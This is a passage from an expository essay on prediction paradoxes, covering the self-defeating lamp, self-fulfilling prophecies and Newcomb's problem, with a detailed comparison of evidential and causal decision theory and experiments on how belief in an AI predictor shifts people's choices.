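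Gijsbers concludes that a predictor can fail even if it is outside the universe and never reveals anything. A machine inside the universe that can run the same prediction procedure can apply it to itself and do the opposite of the result. The procedure then either gives a wrong answer about the machine or gives no answer.

He thus rejects both the idea that perfect knowledge of deterministic laws makes everything predictable and the idea that standing outside the universe would help. He thinks the puzzle still feels paradoxical because people assume that a rational being can always choose to predict rationally, when whether it can depends partly on its surroundings.

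Takács concludes from the argument that no deterministic system can be predicted, which is much too strong. Turing's proof shows that no single procedure succeeds in every case, but it does not produce a machine that defeats every procedure, and a predictor using a different method might predict D without difficulty. Lewis and Richardson had granted something close to this, that for any predictor there could be a chooser who escapes prediction.

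Takács also argues that nobody can predict their own decisions, because learning the prediction changes the brain that has to decide. But a change in the brain need not change the decision. Someone who reads a prediction that she will have tea gains a new belief, and may have tea anyway. As with public forecasts, a prediction can be one of the causes of an event and still be correct.

Rummens replied to Gijsbers in *Erkenntnis* in 2022. He accepted that Gijsbers had found a genuine example of the paradox but denied that all examples depend on undecidability, which is the absence of any general procedure that gives the right answer. The lamp supports him because nothing about it is undecidable. The predictor can work out what the lamp will do after each announcement, but neither announcement will be true. Gijsbers's argument explains the cases in which the machine has to work out the prediction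 for itself. Rummens also thought that a machine which copies a prediction procedure it has never encountered tells us little about how people react to predictions.

### Whether the laws are already there

Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* (2022), objects that Ismael's limits on knowledge do not go far enough, because a predictor could guess. Suppose she has found out every fact about the universe at some past moment and correctly guesses that she has them all, though she cannot be sure. If she then uses the correct laws to calculate the state of the lamp and announces it, she will still be wrong.

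Dorst also imagines a universe like John Conway's game of Life, a grid in which each square's next state depends only on its own current state and those of the eight squares around it. If the grid had visible edges, an inhabitant might explore all of it and rule out distant influences, but the lamp would still prove the announcement false.

Dorst's explanation of what stops the predictor from guessing correctly depends on what laws of nature are. On the Humean view, named after David Hume, laws are patterns in the whole history of the universe, including its future, and do not make anything happen. On the opposing view, laws already exist and govern what comes next.

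Dorst compares Humean laws to a melody. Suppose you have to guess which melody somebody is playing on a piano, but can answer only by playing a note on the same piano. Your note becomes part of the melody, and if the notes are matched to answers in a certain way, it will always make your guess wrong. The predictor's announcement and the lamp's response are likewise part of the history that the laws summarise. If she calculates her announcement from a supposed law and the lamp then makes the announcement false, that law was never a correct summary.

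Dorst thinks there is no such explanation if laws already exist and govern events. The predictor would be like someone who finds a stone tablet on which God has written everything that will happen. She looks up what the lamp will do, reads "light" and announces it. The lamp then stays dark, so she must have misread the tablet, however carefully she checked.

This solution works only if facts about the future do not exist yet, since otherwise they would already determine the correct summary. Dorst admits that this view of time is rarely combined with Humean laws and may conflict with relativity. He also accepts that we could stop at saying the situation is logically impossible, but he would prefer an explanation if one is available.

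There may be a less demanding alternative. Dorst assumes that the predictor calculates correctly and infers that she must be wrong about the laws or the facts. Someone who accepts Gijsbers's argument can question the calculation instead. A predictor with the right laws and facts would have to calculate what happens in a world that contains her own calculation and a lamp that reverses its result. No such calculation can finish, be correct and also supply the announcement. That would be true whether laws govern events or only summarise them.

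On any of these accounts, the lamp limits what an embedded predictor can truthfully tell something that will act against her prediction. She can still announce an eclipse in the newspapers, or correctly predict what the lamp will do if she keeps the prediction in a sealed envelope. The paradox does not count against determinism, since a deterministic lamp is enough to produce it.

### Prophecies that help to cause themselves

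A self-fulfilling prophecy, which comes true because people know about it, is the opposite of the lamp. In Merton's bank run, the rumour caused the failure, but not the reverse. Rennick (2021), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, asks what would happen if the future event also caused the prophecy.

One of her examples is ordinary in this respect. A fortune-teller says that a man will be wearing red shoes on the day he meets his true love, so he wears red shoes every day. The prophecy explains the shoes, but the shoes have no influence on the prophecy. In Garth Nix's fantasy novels, by contrast, a community of seers called the Clayr have visions of themselves admitting new members. They later admit those people because of the vision, and they had the vision because they were going to admit them. The arrows of the causal graph form a circle:

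vision → admission → vision

At least one cause in such a loop usually has to come after its effect. Rennick also considers loops that involve God. Suppose God sees that a follower will die on Wednesday and warns him on Monday to put his affairs in order. The man panics so much at the warning that he dies of a heart attack on Wednesday. If God had kept quiet and the man had died anyway, the death would have caused God's knowledge without the knowledge causing the death.

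The Clayr's vision is both a prediction and a cause. If somebody gave them a fake vision of different recruits, they would admit different people, so the vision causes what they do. (The fake would also break the loop, because its content would come from outside.) If they had been going to admit different people, a genuine vision would have shown those people, so the vision also depends on the event, as a reliable prediction should. The fortune-teller's prophecy passes only the first test, and God's silent knowledge passes only the second. One could object that the Clayr are observing the future rather than predicting it, but their vision would still cause what they do.

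Nothing in the loop explains why the vision shows these recruits and not others. Rennick quotes Lewis's remark about information in time-travel loops: "There is simply no answer". She does not think this makes such loops impossible. Each event in the loop is explained by the one before it, and we cannot give the ultimate origin of ordinary atoms either.

The loops also don't always need unlikely coincidences. If the Clayr trust their visions, they will unsurprisingly act on them. Coincidences are needed when people try to prevent what they have foreseen and accidentally bring it about. In the film *Kung Fu Panda*, a kung fu master learns of a vision that a prisoner will escape and sends a bird to have security increased, but the prisoner picks his lock with one of the bird's feathers.

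If the lamp's future state produced a true vision and someone announced what it showed, something would have to break for the history to be consistent, which would be another kind of accident. Ismael compares the lamp to stories in which a time traveller tries to kill his grandfather but slips on a banana peel.

Ismael also thinks that ordinary decisions are self-fulfilling predictions, even without time travel. If you ask yourself what you will decide, you cannot get the answer wrong, because you answer the question by deciding. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) treats prediction and decision as distinct. Both leave you with a view of your future, but predicting that you will lose requires evidence that losing is likely, while deciding to lose requires something that you think counts in favour of losing. This account fits better with how people deliberate, since someone deciding whether to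 go for a walk does not usually look for evidence that she will go. Ismael can accept the difference, because she claims that evidence does not constrain your answer about what you will decide.

Rennick's last kind of case involves a causal loop in a game show. Billy has always said he would take two boxes rather than one. The predictor looks into the future, sees him take only one, and tells him so before he chooses. He takes one box because she said he would, and she said it because she saw him do it. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor doesn't tell the chooser what she predicted, so he has no announcement to obey or defy.

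## Newcomb's problem and a prediction already made

The physicist William Newcomb invented Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Since the chooser never hears the prediction, most of the debate has been about whether a choice made today can in any sense control a prediction made yesterday, rather than whether the prediction affects the choice.

### The two boxes

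Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, sets out Nozick's version. You have enormous confidence in a being that predicts people's choices and has never been wrong about yours. Box A contains $1,000, and box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take box B alone or take both boxes. Before you choose, the being makes its prediction and prepares box B:

- If it predicts that you will take box B alone, it puts in $1,000,000.
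- If it predicts that you will take both boxes, it leaves box B empty.
- If it predicts that you will choose at random, for example by tossing a coin, it also leaves box B empty.

You know these rules, but you do not know what the being predicted.

Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that Nozick explicitly declined to consider influence backwards in time. Nozick thought that if the being looked into the future and saw your choice, there would be no puzzle, and you should take only box B.

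The possible winnings are:

| | The being predicted "box B alone" | The being predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| You take box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking only box B is that the being has almost certainly foreseen your choice, so box B almost certainly contains the million if you take it alone and nothing if you take both boxes. The argument for taking both is that the million is already in box B or it is not, and either way you get $1,000 more by taking both.

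Nozick added details to strengthen each argument. Everyone who took box B alone in the past became a millionaire, and everyone who took both boxes got $1,000. If you took both, you would be wise to bet that box B was empty. But suppose the far side of box B is glass and a friend sits behind it. Whether your friend sees a million dollars or an empty box, he hopes you will take both.

Nozick found that almost everyone thought the answer was obvious, but that they split almost evenly over what it was. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

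### Two ways of doing the sums

Suppose the being is right about 90% of the people who take box B alone and 90% of the people who take both. The average winnings among people who make each choice are:

Box B alone: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

The advantage of taking one box does not depend on such high accuracy. If the being's accuracy is a, the two averages are equal when

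1,000,000a = 1,001,000(1 − a) + 1,000a

which gives a = 0.5005. Above that, people who take box B alone do better on average. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives the general formula (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the sure prize divided by the value of the uncertain one. A predictor that does barely better than a coin toss is therefore enough to create the problem.

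The predictor has to be accurate both about people who take one box and about people who take two. Isaac Levi pointed out that a high overall success rate does not guarantee this. Suppose that 990 people out of 1,000 take both boxes, and that the predictor predicts "both boxes" every time. It is right 99% of the time, but the ten people who take only box B all find it empty. Craig thinks that Nozick's story rules this out, because everyone in it who took one box got the million.

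The second way of doing the sums starts from the present contents of box B. Let q be the probability that the million is there now. If your choice cannot change what is there, the expected winnings are:

Box B alone: $1,000,000q

Both boxes: $1,000,000q + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever q is. If q is 0.9, for example, the figures are $900,000 and $901,000.

The first calculation uses P(million | box B alone) = 0.9 and P(million | both boxes) = 0.1. The second uses P(million | do(box B alone)) and P(million | do(both boxes)), which both equal q. The barometer example showed the same difference, since a low reading indicated that a storm was probable, but forcing the needle down did not make one more likely.

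### Evidence and influence

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had performed. It uses the first calculation and recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. It uses the second calculation and recommends taking both.

The argument for taking both boxes needs the premise that the choice does not influence what is in box B. Without such a premise, arguing that the outcome is already settled can go badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who does not study because she reasons that studying is a waste of effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it. Her mistake is to ignore that studying makes her more likely to pass.

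Some philosophers think it needs more than that. They say the argument works only if the choice gives no *evidence* about box B either. Nozick answered with an example in which a man's father was either S, who had a fatal hereditary disease, or T, who did not. If S was his father, the man will die of the disease, which also makes people inclined towards intellectual work. He is deciding between graduate school and professional baseball, and slightly prefers graduate school. Nozick gave the outcomes these values:

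| | S was his father | T was his father |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate school | −20 | 100 |
| Baseball | −25 | 95 |

Suppose, to put an invented number on the evidence, that 90% of men in his position who choose graduate school have the disease, against 10% of those who choose baseball. Then the evidential calculation gives:

Graduate school: 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 100 = −8

Baseball: 0.1 × (−25) + 0.9 × 95 = 83

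The expected utility principle recommends baseball by a wide margin. Nozick called that recommendation "perfectly wild", because playing baseball cannot change who the man's father was. Graduate school is better for him by 5 points whoever his father was.

In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper generalised the point by separating two ways to rate an act. An act's *value* measures how welcome the news of it would be, and its *utility* measures how effectively it brings about what the person wants. They thought decisions should follow utility. In *Causal decision theory*, Lewis (1988) likewise objected that EDT recommends "managing the news", which means acting to get good news about things you cannot control.

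The formulas differ in how they connect an act A to a state of the world S. EDT weights each outcome by P(S | A). Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter to Lewis that the weight should be the probability that *if you did A, S would be the case*, and Gibbard and Harper developed the idea. Lewis's own version uses dependency hypotheses. Each of these is a full account of how the things you care about depend causally on what you do now. If K stands for such a hypothesis and U for how good the result would be, then the expected utility of A is

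Σ P(K) U(K and A)

In Newcomb's problem the only hypotheses that matter are that the million is there whatever you do, which has probability q, and that it is absent whatever you do, which has probability 1 − q. The formula therefore gives the second calculation again.

Ellery Eells disputed that EDT recommends one box. He argued that once you know the beliefs and desires the being used to predict your choice, the choice itself gives you no further evidence about box B.

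### Why the two-boxers are poor

People who take one box can reply that they are the ones who get rich. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis answers that people who take both boxes never had a chance at the million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational" and box B was already empty when they chose. He calls the million a "pre-reward" to avoid suggesting that taking one box caused it.

Stalnaker (1980) makes a related point about betting. You should bet against getting the million if you have taken both boxes, and bet on getting it if you have taken only box B. But choosing differently would have changed the fair odds, not the contents of box B.

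Lewis admits that this will not persuade his opponents. He considers whether everyone could at least agree that a good predictor can arrange for irrational people to be rich, but a follower of EDT can deny it. Suppose the predictor promises a million to anyone it expects to make whichever choice is irrational under EDT. The promise makes that choice strong evidence of getting the million, so the choice becomes rational under EDT, and the offer is contradictory. Lewis concludes that the debate is a standoff.

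Defenders of CDT can accept that being disposed to take one box is advantageous. If you acquired that disposition before the being made its prediction, you would cause it to fill box B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise on which it is rational to cultivate the disposition, although the act it later produces is irrational. The compromise addresses how to prepare for the problem, but the two sides still disagree about what to do if you have not prepared.

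### Which way the influence runs

The prediction does not cause the choice. Suppose a thief broke in overnight and swapped the being's written prediction for the opposite one, changing the contents of box B to match. The chooser would not know, and would make the same choice anyway. In the notation used earlier, P(box B alone | do(predict "box B alone")) equals P(box B alone | do(predict "both boxes")). Both sides can agree on this, since neither thinks the being manipulates the chooser's mind.

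They disagree about whether the choice in some sense controls the prediction. Lewis thinks it does not, and that the prediction need not come first as long as the choice has no effect on it. He shows this with a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which two people in separate rooms can each take $1,000 or leave it. Each receives $1 million if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. If the two think alike, each one's choice is evidence of the other's and so serves as a prediction of it. But neither choice affects the other, and Lewis would take the $1,000 however alike they were.

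*Can you control the past?* takes the opposite side and defends what it calls "acausal control". In the essay's example, a distant copy of you does exactly what you do. If you want certain words to appear on his whiteboard, you can write them on your own, and the same words will appear on his even though no signal passes between you.

The example shows that you can sometimes learn what is on a distant whiteboard by deciding what to write on your own. It is less clear whether you also *control* what is there. Lewis could reply that the words on the other board would be there whatever you wrote. But if you had written something else and you and your copy were still identical, your copy would have written it too. The disagreement is over what to hold fixed when imagining a different choice.

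### Whether taking one box needs backward causation

A common objection to taking one box is that it makes sense only if the choice causes the earlier prediction. This would be backward causation, in which the effect comes before its cause (*Backward Causation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

If people knew that backward causation was occurring, CDT would also recommend taking one box. Leslie (1991) points out that the paradox would then disappear. Box B would have been empty before you decided to take both boxes, but your decision would have made it empty. According to Craig, Mackie held in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* that this could justify taking one box, since the choice would affect the earlier prediction, which would in turn affect the money. But Nozick excluded this possibility, so anyone who takes one box in his version needs a different reason.

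The philosopher Huw Price prefers to widen the idea of a cause. He told the New Statesman (2025) that causes are just means to ends. He wants the predictor to put the money in the box, and he says taking one box gets him that: "So it counts as a cause!" But the two sides disagree about whether taking one box gets you the money or is only a sign that you have it. Price would also need to explain why choosing baseball does not get Nozick's man a healthier father.

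Craig denies that any causation is needed if the predictor is God. Craig says that taking box B alone on Tuesday makes it true on Monday that you will, without causing anything. God knows all truths, so he knows this one on Monday. Craig concludes that even people who would take both boxes in the original problem should take one if God has filled box B.

His advice seems right for that case, but the case may still involve backward causation under another name. Suppose that at the last moment a stranger tosses a coin and forces you to take one box or both according to the result. God would have foreseen the toss, so the contents of box B would match what you took. (This leaves aside Nozick's rule about choosing at random.) Then P(million | do(box B alone)) = 1 and P(million | do(both boxes)) = 0, so on the interventionist account the choice is a cause of what is in the box. Money in a box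 is physical, unlike the truth of a statement, so it is harder to say that the dependence is purely a matter of meaning.

Terry Horgan's defence of one-boxing does not need a God who sees the future. It relies on the difference between two counterfactuals:

- If I took both boxes, I would get $1,000 more than if I took one.
- If I took both boxes, the being would have predicted it and left box B empty.

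Lewis holds the past fixed when he imagines a different choice, so he accepts that the prediction would still have been the same. Horgan instead holds the predictor's accuracy fixed, so he accepts that the prediction would have been different. Horgan's claim is a backtracking counterfactual, meaning that it reasons from a change in a later event to a change in an earlier one. It can be true without the choice causing the prediction.

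*Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation* explains that we imagine a different choice by constructing a story about a world that is not the actual one. If we change only the choice, we get a person who was about to go left until the last instant and then inexplicably went right. Changing the past as well gives a more coherent story. We work backwards from the choice when we construct this story, but within it causes still come before their effects.

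Fourny (2019), in *Contingent free choice*, expresses the idea in Lewis's own formal terms. Let A₁ and A₂ mean that someone takes one box or two, and let P₁ and P₂ mean that the being predicted one or two. Write A₂ > P₂ for "if she had taken two boxes, the being would have predicted two". In the actual world, all of the following can be true:

A₁ and P₁ and (A₂ > P₂)

In Newcomb's problem, a player takes one box, as the predictor foresaw, and the predictor would also have been right if she had taken two. Fourny thinks that one-boxers and two-boxers each have a reasonable idea of free choice. For two-boxers, the past would have been the same whatever she chose, while for one-boxers, she could have chosen differently and the prediction would still have been correct. He regards both answers as rational, given the idea of freedom behind each.

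These arguments show that taking one box does not presuppose backward causation, but not that it is the right choice. A backtracking counterfactual can be true and still be a poor guide to action. For example, pushing a barometer's needle up does not prevent a storm, even if a higher reading would have meant a higher pressure.

Horgan therefore also had to argue that decisions should follow the backtracking counterfactual. He reasoned that you are almost certain the being has predicted correctly, whatever you think you will do, so you should ignore possibilities in which it is wrong. Eells replied that this argument assumes its conclusion, since the being's accuracy is independent of your choice only if backtracking is allowed. Horgan answered that he meant independence from your *beliefs* about what you would choose. He later called the debate a "hopeless stalemate".

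Craig thinks Horgan gave up too soon. He favours a different table, which he takes from John Ferejohn:

| | The being is right | The being is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| You take box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither choice is better in both columns, so Craig compares the averages and takes one box. But if the million is already in box B, taking that box alone makes the being's prediction correct, and taking both makes it wrong. If box B is empty, the reverse is true. Your choice therefore influences which column you are in, so a follower of CDT cannot treat the columns' probabilities as fixed. The new table describes the same situation and does not settle the dispute.

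### If the predictor is certain to be right

If the being is certain to be right, nobody will ever walk away with $0 or $1,001,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Howard Sobel, calls it an oversimplification to conclude that the choice is therefore between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Someone who takes box B alone is certain to get the million, but she would still have done better to take both. Lewis, too, would take both boxes however reliable the prediction was.

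Craig distinguishes a being that never errs from one that cannot err. If the being cannot err, there is no possible situation in which you take both boxes and find the million. Craig thinks that in that case even Lewis's way of assessing counterfactuals supports taking only one box, because no possible world combines the same past with a different choice.

Whether CDT should recommend taking one box depends on what "could not err" means. If the being is right only as long as nothing interferes, something unusual might change your choice without changing what is in box B, so CDT still recommends taking both boxes. (Whether you could choose differently is the old question about foreknowledge and a fixed past.) But if the contents of box B would match even a choice that a stranger forced on you, taking one box is a way of getting the million, so CDT recommends it.

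The recommendation changes because the choice now affects what is in the box. Raising the being's accuracy from 99.9% to 100% would not alone change the recommendation.

### When both boxes are transparent

Suppose now that box B is transparent too. Before you choose, you can see whether the million is there, so you know what the being predicted. The prediction can therefore influence your choice.

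To be right, the being now has to predict how you will react to what it puts in the box. There are four possible ways to react:

| If you see the million | If you see an empty box | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B alone | Take box B alone | "Box B alone" |
| Take both | Take both | "Both boxes" |
| Take box B alone | Take both | Either |
| Take both | Take box B alone | Neither |

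In the first two rows, what you see doesn't affect your choice. In the third, the prediction is self-fulfilling, like the forecast about the founder's start-up. The being can give you $1,000,000 or $1,000 and be right either way. In the fourth, you act like the lamp that lights only when someone announces "dark", and the being will be wrong whatever it does. So in this version, a being can be certain of predicting correctly only if people who would react in the fourth way never play.

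EDT and CDT mostly agree when you can see what is in box B. If you trust your eyes, your choice gives you no further evidence about the box's contents, so both theories tell you to take the extra $1,000. If the being knows that you follow either theory, it will leave box B empty and you will get only $1,000. Someone who would leave the $1,000 behind even after seeing the million would be richer, but they could no longer justify leaving it on the grounds that taking it would be evidence that box B is empty.

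Craig considers a chooser who can see the contents and has already resolved to take one box. He thinks she would not change her mind, because she would know that if she took both, the million would turn out to be a hallucination or otherwise unreal. This requires her to trust the predictor more than her own eyes. With an ordinary predictor, seeing a million dollars in a box is better evidence that the money is there than any record of past predictions.

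### People who believe in the predictor

Someone may choose one box because she believes in a predictor, even if nobody has predicted anything. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this in four preregistered studies with 1,305 participants. Box A held $1, and box B held $3 or nothing. The researchers told some participants that an AI had already predicted their choice and that nothing they did could now change what was in box B. In fact a script, not an AI, fixed each "prediction" in advance.

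In the first study, 41 of 100 participants took box B alone when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when they thought a random wheel had determined what was in the box. The script always "predicted" one box, so box B always held $3 for the AI group, and everyone in that group who took it alone gave up a dollar by leaving box A.

The second study had 601 participants. Some of them first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot instructed to make them feel "understood" and "predicted". Of these, 42% took one box, compared with 45% of those who only read that an AI had made a prediction. With a random generator, 15.3% took one box, whether or not they had first watched some trial draws. The chat therefore had no detectable effect, and mentioning an AI was enough to raise the share of participants who took one box.

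Combining the two studies, Naito and Shirado calculated that the AI story multiplied the odds of taking one box by 3.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.45 to 4.70. (This refers to odds, such as 41 to 59, so it does not mean that 3.39 times as many people took one box.)

The third study used imaginary situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, based on a prediction of whether you will go to interviews elsewhere, and you must choose whether to turn down another interview. Across three such stories, participants made the choice equivalent to taking one box in 10.6% of cases without a predictor, 26.7% with an AI and 36.6% with a human expert, so the effect is not specific to AI.

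Naito and Shirado think that the AI story made people reason more like followers of EDT, but their numbers only partly support this. With prizes of $1 and $3, Lewis's formula implies that EDT favors taking one box only if the predictor's accuracy is above (1 + 1/3)/2, or about 67%. Participants in the second study who heard about an AI expected it, on average, to be right about 62% or 63% of the time. EDT would recommend taking both boxes to a person with that average belief, assuming they expected the AI to be equally accurate about either choice. Some individuals may have expected much higher accuracy, but people who took one box did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than people who took both did. The participants' written explanations fit Naito and Shirado's view better, since people who took one box often mentioned the prediction, while people who took both more often described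 their choice as independent of it.

In these three studies, participants chose without knowing the prediction, so only the belief that someone had made one could affect their choice. In the fourth study, 201 participants played five rounds and saw the prediction and the result after each one. The script always predicted one box for half of them and two boxes for the other half.

The share of people taking one box stayed about the same when the script always predicted one box, but fell to 30.6% by the last round when it always predicted two. Overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the script never changed. Accuracy started close to 50% because the script gave opposite predictions to two similar groups. If 40% of each group takes one box, for example, the script is right about 40% of one group and 60% of the other.

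Naito and Shirado describe the rise as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The content of the predictions did influence later choices, but perhaps only by changing how much participants won. When the script always predicted two boxes, box B was always empty, so anyone who took it alone got nothing and had a financial reason to switch. A random machine that kept leaving box B empty might have had the same effect, but the fourth study did not include one. Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy averaged 57.6% and hardly changed over the five rounds, so the shift does not seem to have come from growing trust in the AI.

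The people in the second study who never chatted with the AI were in much the same position as Nozick's readers. They knew there was supposed to be a prediction, but not how anyone could have made it.

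## Whether the predictor needs a causal mechanism

Philosophers disagree about whether the chooser needs to know anything about how the predictor works. Some think it is enough to stipulate that the predictor is right 90% of the time, because the chooser can work from that number. Others think nobody can decide sensibly without some idea of the predictor's method, and that much of the disagreement over which boxes to take arises because descriptions of the puzzle leave this out.

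The theories seem to support the first view, because neither one uses the predictor's method in its calculation. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares what each theory requires. A follower of EDT needs only a record of how similar people chose and what they won. A follower of CDT needs to know what people would win if somebody assigned them their choices at random, in a way the predictor could not foresee. Nobody has to run that experiment in Newcomb's problem, because the story already rules out any effect of the choice on the boxes.

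The doubters raise different objections. An author can answer Levi's objection about the overall success rate by stating the predictor's accuracy for each choice. Mackie's is harder to answer, because he thought that no conceivable situation would fit everything the story naturally suggests, and that it is pointless to ask what to do if the chooser's character already fixes the choice. In 2018 José Luis Bermúdez challenged those who think the puzzle counts against EDT to describe a complete case and explain how a rational person in it could arrive at the required probabilities.

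Neal takes up that challenge in his August 2026 paper. He thinks the debate has lasted 57 years because people have not pictured the problem concretely. He argues that once they do, CDT always gives the right answer, though the right answer is not always the same.

### What the chooser knows about herself

A success rate of 90% is an average over everyone who has played. EDT requires something else, which is the chooser's own probability given everything she knows. Neal therefore adds a requirement that most versions of the puzzle leave unstated. Let C mean that the prediction is correct, let R be the predictor's accuracy, and let K be all that the chooser knows, including how her deliberations are going. Then

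P(C | box B alone, K) = P(C | both boxes, K) = R

Nothing she knows should give her a reason to think the predictor is better or worse at predicting her than at predicting other people.

A story that Viger, Hefer and Viger published in 2019 shows how easily this can fail. An oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, interviews two contestants on a game show. The first, a single working parent, takes only box B and wins the million. The second, a graduate student in philosophy, says that Cassandra asked her only whether she was a philosophy graduate student. She takes both boxes, her classmates nod, and box B is empty.

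Viger and his co-authors favour taking one box, and Neal thinks they meant to make fun of the student. But she did the right thing by either theory. She knew that Cassandra had only one fact about her and that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so before choosing she could work out that box B was empty. From her point of view, the prediction was almost certain to be right if she took both boxes and wrong if she took one. EDT therefore compares $0 for taking one box with $1,000 for taking both.

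Neal tries to repair the story by supposing that the student has just arrived from a career in military intelligence and has no idea what other philosophy students think about the boxes. If she considers herself typical of them, her choice is evidence of what most of them do, and so of what Cassandra predicted. But if she thinks her background makes her unusual, she has no reason to apply the 99% to herself, and the requirement fails again.

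This is a serious problem for the view that a chooser needs to know only how accurate the predictor is. Cassandra is equally accurate in every case, but EDT's advice to the student, unlike CDT's, changes with what the student knows about Cassandra's method.

### A cause in the chooser's character

The most natural mechanism is a common cause. Something about the chooser, such as her education or temperament, leads her to choose as she does, and the predictor detects it:

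prediction ← character → choice

As in Nozick's version, CDT recommends both boxes. What EDT recommends depends on how much of her own character she can observe.

Philosophers usually discuss this with a medical case much like Nozick's hereditary disease. A lesion causes cancer and also makes people want to smoke, but smoking itself does no harm. Almost everyone agrees that somebody who enjoys smoking should smoke, though EDT seems to advise against it. The usual defence of EDT is that the lesion works by producing a craving, or "tickle". A smoker who notices the craving already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no more. Eells's argument that a choice gives no further evidence about box B is a general form of this defence. He thought that a common cause could affect a rational chooser's choice only through her beliefs and desires, which she already knows.

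Neal replies that the lesion could also affect which decision theory a person uses. Suppose everyone has an equally strong desire to smoke and knows the facts about the lesion, but people with the lesion tend to reason like followers of CDT. A craving then doesn't reveal who has the lesion, and a person finds out which kind of reasoner she is only by reaching a decision. Eells rejected this possibility because he thought rational people all use the correct rule. Neal answers that this assumes that nobody makes mistakes about decision theory, and that philosophers have clearly been making them for decades. If all choosers were perfectly rational, they would also all choose alike, and predicting their choices would take no skill.

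Neal seems right about this. Eells's defence works when the predictor detects something the chooser can also detect, but Newcomb's problem fixes the chooser's beliefs and desires in advance, so differences in choice have to come from something other than those beliefs and desires.

Wolfgang Spohn draws the graph differently. He thinks that people have in effect decided about the boxes before the prediction, even if they have never thought about them, and that deliberating only reveals a view they already had:

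prediction ← latent decision → act

On this graph the decision influences the prediction, so a follower of CDT should take one box. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion, so he insists that the chooser have plenty of time after the boxes are filled.

Two proposals for a physical predictor give the chooser very little time to deliberate. Slezak suggested in 2013 that a machine could use brain recordings, which can show a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. But nobody can weigh the arguments in under half a second, so such a machine would detect a decision that the chooser had already made. In 1998 Schmidt described a highly accurate predictor that gives the chooser one minute. Neal finds no backward causation in the ordinary sense here, only a prediction that comes before a choice, and on that reading CDT recommends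 taking both boxes. Schmidt thought it best to view the scenario as backward causation anyway, and if the choice did cause the prediction, CDT would recommend taking only one. Neal adds that if Schmidt's argument depends on the time limit, the paper refutes itself, because Schmidt must have thought about the problem for more than a minute to write it.

### Predicting from group membership

To show that an ordinary predictor could create the problem, Neal describes one that sorts people into groups and knows how often each group takes one box. Suppose 800 of 1,000 people belong to a group in which 5% take only box B, and the other 200 belong to a group in which 55% do. The large group then has 40 one-boxers and the small group has 110.

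If the predictor goes with the majority in each group, it correctly predicts 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89%). To make the two rates equal, it can predict "box B alone" for everyone in the small group and for a randomly chosen 13.9% of the large one. It then correctly predicts 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, far above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to favour one box.

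Collecting the data would require some dishonesty. People may not do with real boxes what they say they would do with imaginary ones, so the predictor has to run trials on people who believe that it already has a stated accuracy. Their belief may affect how they choose, and so how accurately anyone can predict them. The predictor therefore has to adjust the stated accuracy until it matches what it can achieve, which makes the figure a kind of self-consistent prediction. Neal admits that 50% might be the only self-consistent accuracy in some populations, but thinks this unlikely.

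A 1992 experiment by the psychologists Shafir and Tversky gives some support. They told 40 participants that a program had used their answers to earlier questions to predict whether they would take one box or two. No such program existed, and 65% took one box. Afterward, they found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Because they chose the rule using the same 40 people, it would probably be less accurate for new participants.

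Neal's requirement about what the chooser knows is harder to satisfy. If she knows which group she belongs to and how often the predictor announces "box B alone" for that group, her choice gives her no further evidence of the prediction, and EDT recommends both boxes. If the groups depend on something she can't observe, such as brain volume or a gene variant, her choice is evidence of her group and therefore of the prediction. Neal proves that the requirement can also hold when she knows her group, as long as nothing she knows distinguishes it from the others. Private knowledge is the greatest threat to the requirement. For example, a chooser who has just thought of a new argument for taking both boxes may doubt that anyone could have foreseen it from her brain volume.

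Neal concludes that an ordinary Newcomb problem is at least easy to imagine. The graph is

prediction ← group ← background → choice

and the two theories disagree. He thinks the chooser should take both boxes, and argues for it through a simpler case in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everybody.

In this case, the predictor has found out what share of a city's population takes one box. It fills box B for everyone if that share is above half and for no one if it is below. The participants know that the share is either 80% or 20%, but not which. If they start out thinking the two equally likely and see themselves as typical, then

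P(share is 80% | I take one box) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The same calculation gives an 80% chance that box B is empty for someone who takes both. Under EDT, the expected value is therefore $800,000 for one box and $201,000 for both. But everyone in the city finds the same thing in box B, so two-boxers always go home with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection to two-boxing doesn't apply there.

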